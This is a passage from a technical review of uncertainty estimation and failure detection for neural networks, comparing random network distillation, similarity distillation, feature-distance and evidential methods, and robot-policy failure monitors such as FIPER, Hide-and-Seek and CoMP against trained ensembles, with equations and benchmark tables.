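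- Training uses squared error and the whole dataset at every step, takes infinitely small steps, and continues until it converges.
- The dataset is fixed, which is not true of an agent that keeps learning as it acts.

Because of the first assumption, if an engineer makes the two RND networks smaller than the controller's network to save computation, even the idealised score matches an ensemble of the small networks, not an ensemble of networks like the controller's.

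Zanger and colleagues tested finite-width networks on a small synthetic problem with ten training points in three dimensions. They compared the variance of 512 separate networks with the error of one RND pair with 512 outputs, at 5,000 test points. The two quantities agreed poorly in narrow networks and better as width grew. This supports the theory, but the networks had only two layers, so the experiment is weak evidence about deep image networks that learn new features during training.

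The outputs also share hidden layers. They are still statistically independent at infinite width, but in a real network their errors may be correlated. Adding outputs would then reduce the noise in the score by less than the theory predicts.

Because of this equivalence, RND shares the ensemble's blind spots. If the predictor and target are both linear, the predictor's error at (100, 0) in the motor example is zero. RND has a further weakness because it is trained without labels. An ensemble's features adapt to the task, so its members may learn to ignore clouds above a runway, whereas an RND predictor may flag a new pattern of clouds as out-of-distribution.

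A modified target can also make the error match a Bayesian posterior. Zanger and colleagues build a target that supplies the missing part of the kernel, which He and colleagues added to each ensemble member. They prove that, under the same infinite-width assumptions, the errors are then exact samples from the posterior, centred on zero.

### Training a model to predict the ensemble's variance

Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, estimate the variance of an infinite ensemble without training any of its members. Their starting point is the corrected ensemble of He and colleagues, whose variance at $x$ is

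$$\Theta(x,x) - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\Theta(X,x).$$

The first term is the uncertainty before training, and the second is how much the data reduces it. Computing the second term directly requires inverting a matrix with one row per training example, which is impractical for large datasets.

The second term is also the prediction that a wide network would make at $x$ if its training labels were the similarities $\Theta(X,x)$ between each training input and $x$. Training a new network for every test input would be absurd, so CSD gives one model a second input, the context $c$. It learns to output the similarity $\Theta(x_i,c)$ for many pairs of training inputs and contexts. During operation, the new input takes both places, and the score is

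$$\Theta(x,x) - g(x,x),$$

where $g$ is the trained model.

In the practical version, $g(x,c)$ is the dot product of two feature vectors, one for the input and one for the context. The kernel uses only the gradients of an untrained network's last layer. The contexts can be the training inputs, altered copies of them, or any other unlabelled data.

Zanger and colleagues trained classifiers on one of four sets of small images (digits, clothing, Japanese characters and letters) and tested detection on the others and on distorted images. The averages were:

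| Method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.4% | 0.857 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 96.9% | 0.923 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 97.2% | 0.940 |
| RND | 96.2% | 0.944 |
| CSD, training images as contexts | 96.3% | 0.966 |
| CSD, altered training images as contexts | 96.3% | 0.982 |
| CSD, unlabelled OOD images as contexts | 96.3% | 0.986 |

RND and CSD detected unfamiliar images at least as well as ensembles of 15 networks, although the ensembles classified familiar images more accurately. The version in the last row was trained on images from the distributions it had to detect, so it is not a fair comparison for a monitor meant to detect unexpected inputs. Using altered training images instead gave nearly the same benefit.

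CSD also worked as a reward for exploring a simulated maze, where it was the only method tested that reached the goal in every run. The maze images were much more complex than those in the detection test, but the agent kept learning from what it found, unlike a controller with fixed weights.

The main risk is that $g$ must extrapolate to contexts it has never seen, which are the ones a detector is meant to catch. In the motor example, the exact score is $2 - 1 = 1$ at (1, 1) and $10{,}000 - 10{,}000 = 0$ at (100, 0). If $g$ were wrong by 1% at (100, 0), the score there would be 100 or −100. An engineer could not tell whether a high score came from ensemble variance or from an error in the model that estimates it.

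### Distance in feature space

Distance-aware methods compare a new input's features, the values in a late hidden layer, with those of the training data. Liu and colleagues proposed SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) in 2020. It replaces the network's final layer with an approximate Gaussian process. For regression with unit noise, its uncertainty is

$$\sigma^2(x) = \phi(x)^{\mathsf T}\Big(I + \sum_i \phi(x_i)\,\phi(x_i)^{\mathsf T}\Big)^{-1}\phi(x),$$

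where $\phi$ applies fixed random cosine functions to the features. An input far from the training features has a $\phi(x)$ that the sum barely covers, so its variance stays high.

DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty), from Mukhoti and colleagues, is simpler. After ordinary training, an engineer fits one Gaussian to the features $z$ of each class and scores new inputs by their density:

$$q(z) = \sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal N(z;\,\mu_c,\Sigma_c),$$

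where $\pi_c$ is the share of training examples in class $c$. A low density means an unfamiliar input. Both methods need one forward pass and a matrix calculation that is small compared with a large image network. Mukhoti and colleagues reported that DDU matched deep ensembles on several image benchmarks.

These methods fail when the network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones, a problem researchers call feature collapse. A classifier that needs only colour to tell its training signs apart may discard shape. A red balloon could then have the same features as a stop sign, and no measure of distance between features could separate them. The members of an ensemble are trained separately and may discard different details, so they have some chance of disagreeing about the balloon.

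SNGP and DDU try to prevent collapse by limiting how strongly each layer can stretch or shrink distances. They use residual blocks, which add a learned correction $r(x)$ to their input. If the correction changes by at most $\alpha$ times the change in input, with $\alpha < 1$, then

$$\lVert (x + r(x)) - (x' + r(x'))\rVert \ge (1-\alpha)\,\lVert x - x'\rVert,$$

so a block can't map two different inputs to the same features. The protection weakens quickly with depth, however. With $\alpha = 0.5$, ten blocks guarantee only that distances shrink by no more than a factor of about 1,000. Layers that reduce the image's resolution discard information as well, and the bound doesn't cover them.

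In *Coherent Moment Propagation*, Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026) found signs of similar information loss in a large robot policy. They gave it ten tabletop tasks with increasingly vague instructions, such as "Put the fruit in the bowl" instead of a sentence naming the banana and the red bowl. Vaguer instructions generally reduced the success rate, but uncertainty scores based on the policy's last-layer features barely changed. Adding image and language features from earlier in the policy, which required no retraining, made all but one of the scores rise as the instructions became vaguer.

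### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible predictions. In the classifier that Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir proposed in 2018, the network outputs an amount of evidence $e_c \ge 0$ for each of $C$ classes. With $\alpha_c = e_c + 1$ and $S = \sum_c \alpha_c$, the predicted probability and the uncertainty are

$$\hat p_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{C}{S}.$$

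If the evidence is 18 for "obstacle" and 0 for "no obstacle", the probability of an obstacle is 95% and the uncertainty is 0.1. With no evidence for either, the probability is 50% and the uncertainty is 1. A single forward pass provides both numbers, so this method needs the least computation of any in the table.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) object that the training loss gives the network no incentive to output epistemic uncertainty correctly. The main part of the original loss shows the problem:

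$$\sum_c \left[(y_c - \hat p_c)^2 + \frac{\hat p_c(1-\hat p_c)}{S+1}\right],$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. For any fixed probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, the second term keeps shrinking as $S$ grows. The best strategy is therefore to output unlimited evidence, however little data there is. In practice, a penalty on misleading evidence stops this growth, but its strength is a setting that the engineer chooses.

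Suppose a flexible network is trained on 10 examples of one ambiguous scene and 10,000 of another, and half the examples of each contain an obstacle. The same output minimizes the average loss for both scenes, so the network will probably output the same evidence for both, even though epistemic uncertainty should be much lower for the second.

Shen and colleagues partly defended evidential networks in 2024. They agree that the uncertainty values are unreliable, but argue that the networks are better understood as OOD detectors related to the energy score, in which case only the ranking of inputs matters. They also suggest modelling uncertainty about the network's weights, which would bring back some of the computation that evidential networks were meant to avoid.

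The defence does not guarantee a good ranking either. The loss is computed only on training inputs, so the evidence for other inputs depends on how the network extrapolates. If every layer, including the output, uses ReLU activations and no bias terms, scaling up an input scales its evidence by the same factor, and the network becomes more certain as the input moves away from the training data.

### Monitors for pretrained robot policies

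The case for single-network detectors is strongest for large pretrained robot policies. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a short sequence of commands, called an action chunk. One such policy, π0.5, has 7.2 GB of weights, so an ensemble of five would need 36 GB for the weights alone. Training five would also multiply an already large training bill.

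Römer and colleagues introduced FIPER in 2025 for policies that generate their commands from random noise. It combines two scores:

1. RND, applied to the policy's internal features, measures whether the observation is unfamiliar.
2. Action-chunk entropy measures how widely several action chunks sampled from the same policy vary.
3. FIPER averages each score over a short window and raises an alarm only if both exceed their thresholds.

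The thresholds come from a small set of successful runs, so FIPER needs no examples of failure. Requiring both scores to cross their thresholds avoids an alarm for a harmless novelty, such as a new tablecloth, if the policy's commands remain consistent. However, FIPER also raises no alarm when the policy is consistently wrong. Römer and colleagues reported that FIPER's warnings were more accurate and earlier than those of existing methods in five simulated and real environments.

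Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, compared many monitors on π0.5 and two other policies. They measured balanced accuracy at telling failed runs from successful ones. Time-weighted accuracy also penalises late alarms. On the policy OpenVLA, which succeeded in 51% of its runs, the results for tasks seen in training the monitors included:

| Monitor | Balanced accuracy | Time-weighted accuracy |
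|---|---|---|
| Highest entropy of the policy's outputs | 0.514 | 0.455 |
| RND | 0.526 | 0.493 |
| Action-chunk entropy | 0.607 | 0.516 |
| STAC, which checks that successive action chunks are consistent | 0.665 | 0.545 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.670 | 0.604 |
| Distance to the nearest neighbours | 0.758 | 0.632 |

RND was barely better than chance here, although it had matched 15 networks on small images. The table lists results for FIPER's two components separately, so it doesn't show how well they would work together. On new tasks, the scores fell to 0.639 for nearest-neighbour distance and 0.513 for Mahalanobis distance, probably because a new task looks unfamiliar whether or not the robot will fail at it.

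The monitor that Park and colleagues propose, Hide-and-Seek, learns from failures instead. A small recurrent network reads the policy's internal features at each step and outputs a failure score $s_t$. The training data record only whether each run failed, not when. For each pair of a failed and a successful run, one part of the loss is

$$\max\!\left(0,\; m - \max_t s_t^{\text{fail}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\right),$$

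which pushes the highest score in the failed run above the highest in the successful one by a margin $m$. A second part rewards scores that are higher after their sharpest rise than before it.

Hide-and-Seek needs no extra evaluations of the policy because it uses features the policy has already computed. Park and colleagues report that its balanced accuracy was up to 11.7% higher than that of the best competing trained classifier. It was also 13.1% more accurate than a monitor based on a vision-language model and over 2,000 times as fast. But it requires collecting failed runs, and it may miss kinds of failure that those runs don't contain. None of the sampling methods in the table uses separately trained policies, so the comparison doesn't show how a deep ensemble would have done.

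### Trained ensembles against a single robot policy

Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues did include trained ensembles. They studied policies based on flow matching, which start from random noise $x_0$ and turn it into an action chunk in $T$ small steps:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \frac{1}{T}\,v_\theta(x_i, t_i),$$

where the network $v_\theta$ outputs a velocity. To avoid training more policies, they keep every layer fixed except the last and fit a Gaussian distribution to that layer's weights, called a Laplace approximation. The remaining problem is to work out how much uncertainty in those weights changes the finished action chunk.

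An earlier method, BayesDiff, treats the weights as if the policy drew new ones at every step. Suppose the velocity is a single uncertain number with variance $s^2$. The same number applies at every step, so the final position has variance $s^2$. BayesDiff adds $T$ independent contributions of $s^2/T^2$ each, giving

$$T \times \frac{s^2}{T^2} = \frac{s^2}{T}.$$

With 50 steps, BayesDiff's estimate is 2% of the true variance. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the same collapse happens under mild conditions on the network. On three simulated manipulation tasks from the robomimic benchmark, BayesDiff recovered only 6% to 23% of the variance they measured with thousands of weight samples.

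Coherent Moment Propagation (CoMP) also tracks the covariance between the weights and the developing action chunk, and it recovered the variance to within 0.2%. The better of its two versions, CoMP-UKF, follows a set of chosen points through every step and needs $2D+1$ network evaluations per step, where $D$ is the number of values in an action chunk.

The researchers then tested failure detection on the robomimic tasks with small policies and on nine tasks from the LIBERO-90 benchmark with π0.5. They set each threshold from 20 successful runs per task. The table shows balanced accuracy:

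| Detector | Policies trained | Small policies, robomimic | π0.5, LIBERO-90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesDiff | 1 | 0.652 | 0.633 |
| Entropy across weight samples | 1 | 0.738 | 0.770 |
| Velocity disagreement across weight samples | 1 | 0.772 | 0.757 |
| CoMP-UKF | 1 | 0.773 | 0.794 |
| Trained ensemble, mutual-information score | 2 | 0.825 | Not tested |
| Trained ensemble, velocity disagreement | 2 | 0.831 | Not tested |

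Trained ensembles still led on robomimic by five to six percentage points, even with only two members. The velocity-disagreement rows give the most direct comparison because they use the same score and differ only in where the weights come from. Two separately trained policies reached 0.831, while weight samples from around one policy reached 0.772. This fits Fort and colleagues' finding that separate training runs produce more varied functions than sampling around one solution.

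The result covers three tasks and does not establish that ensembles would perform best on π0.5. The researchers did not train a second copy of π0.5, a step that single-policy methods are designed to avoid. CoMP-UKF did better than a two-member ensemble on a different problem, choosing demonstrations for further training of a smaller VLA policy. CoMP-UKF raised the success rate there by an average of 3.5 percentage points over random selection.

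Detection times are available for CoMP and for an ensemble of last-layer weight samples with the same number of evaluations. The times are fractions of the longest allowed episode and cover only failures that raised an alarm:

| Detector and test | Evaluations per step | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight samples, robomimic | 225 | 0.772 | 0.332 |
| CoMP-UKF, robomimic | 225 | 0.773 | 0.329 |
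| Weight samples, LIBERO-90 | 141 | 0.763 | 0.529 |
| CoMP-UKF, LIBERO-90 | 141 | 0.794 | 0.474 |

On LIBERO-90, CoMP-UKF raised its alarm on average at about the 38th of 80 decisions. We cannot tell whether that left time to prevent the failures without knowing when each one began.

π0.5 takes ten steps to generate an action chunk, so CoMP-UKF needs 1,410 evaluations of the part of the network that generates actions. The policy alone needs ten. On an Nvidia A100, each decision took 1.85 seconds and up to 10.8 GB of memory. The policy executes five commands per decision, and at 20 commands a second they last only a quarter of a second. The robot would have to stop and wait after every chunk, or check only some of its decisions. Even the fastest of the single-policy estimators that the researchers timed took 0.5 seconds.

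Two full copies of π0.5 would need 14.4 GB for their weights, but generating one action chunk from each would take only 20 evaluations of the action network in total. A trained ensemble could therefore run faster than CoMP, depending on how many action chunks the ensemble's score requires. CoMP's clearest advantages are in training and storage. Fitting its weight distribution for π0.5 took 21 minutes, and the result occupies 206 MB, less than 3% of the policy's size.

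For the small robomimic policies, using a single network saves little even in training time. Training one policy took 8 to 49 minutes on a desktop GPU, so an engineer could train a second in under an hour and get the more accurate detector. However, all these detectors were tested on recorded runs, so no robot changed its behaviour after an alarm.
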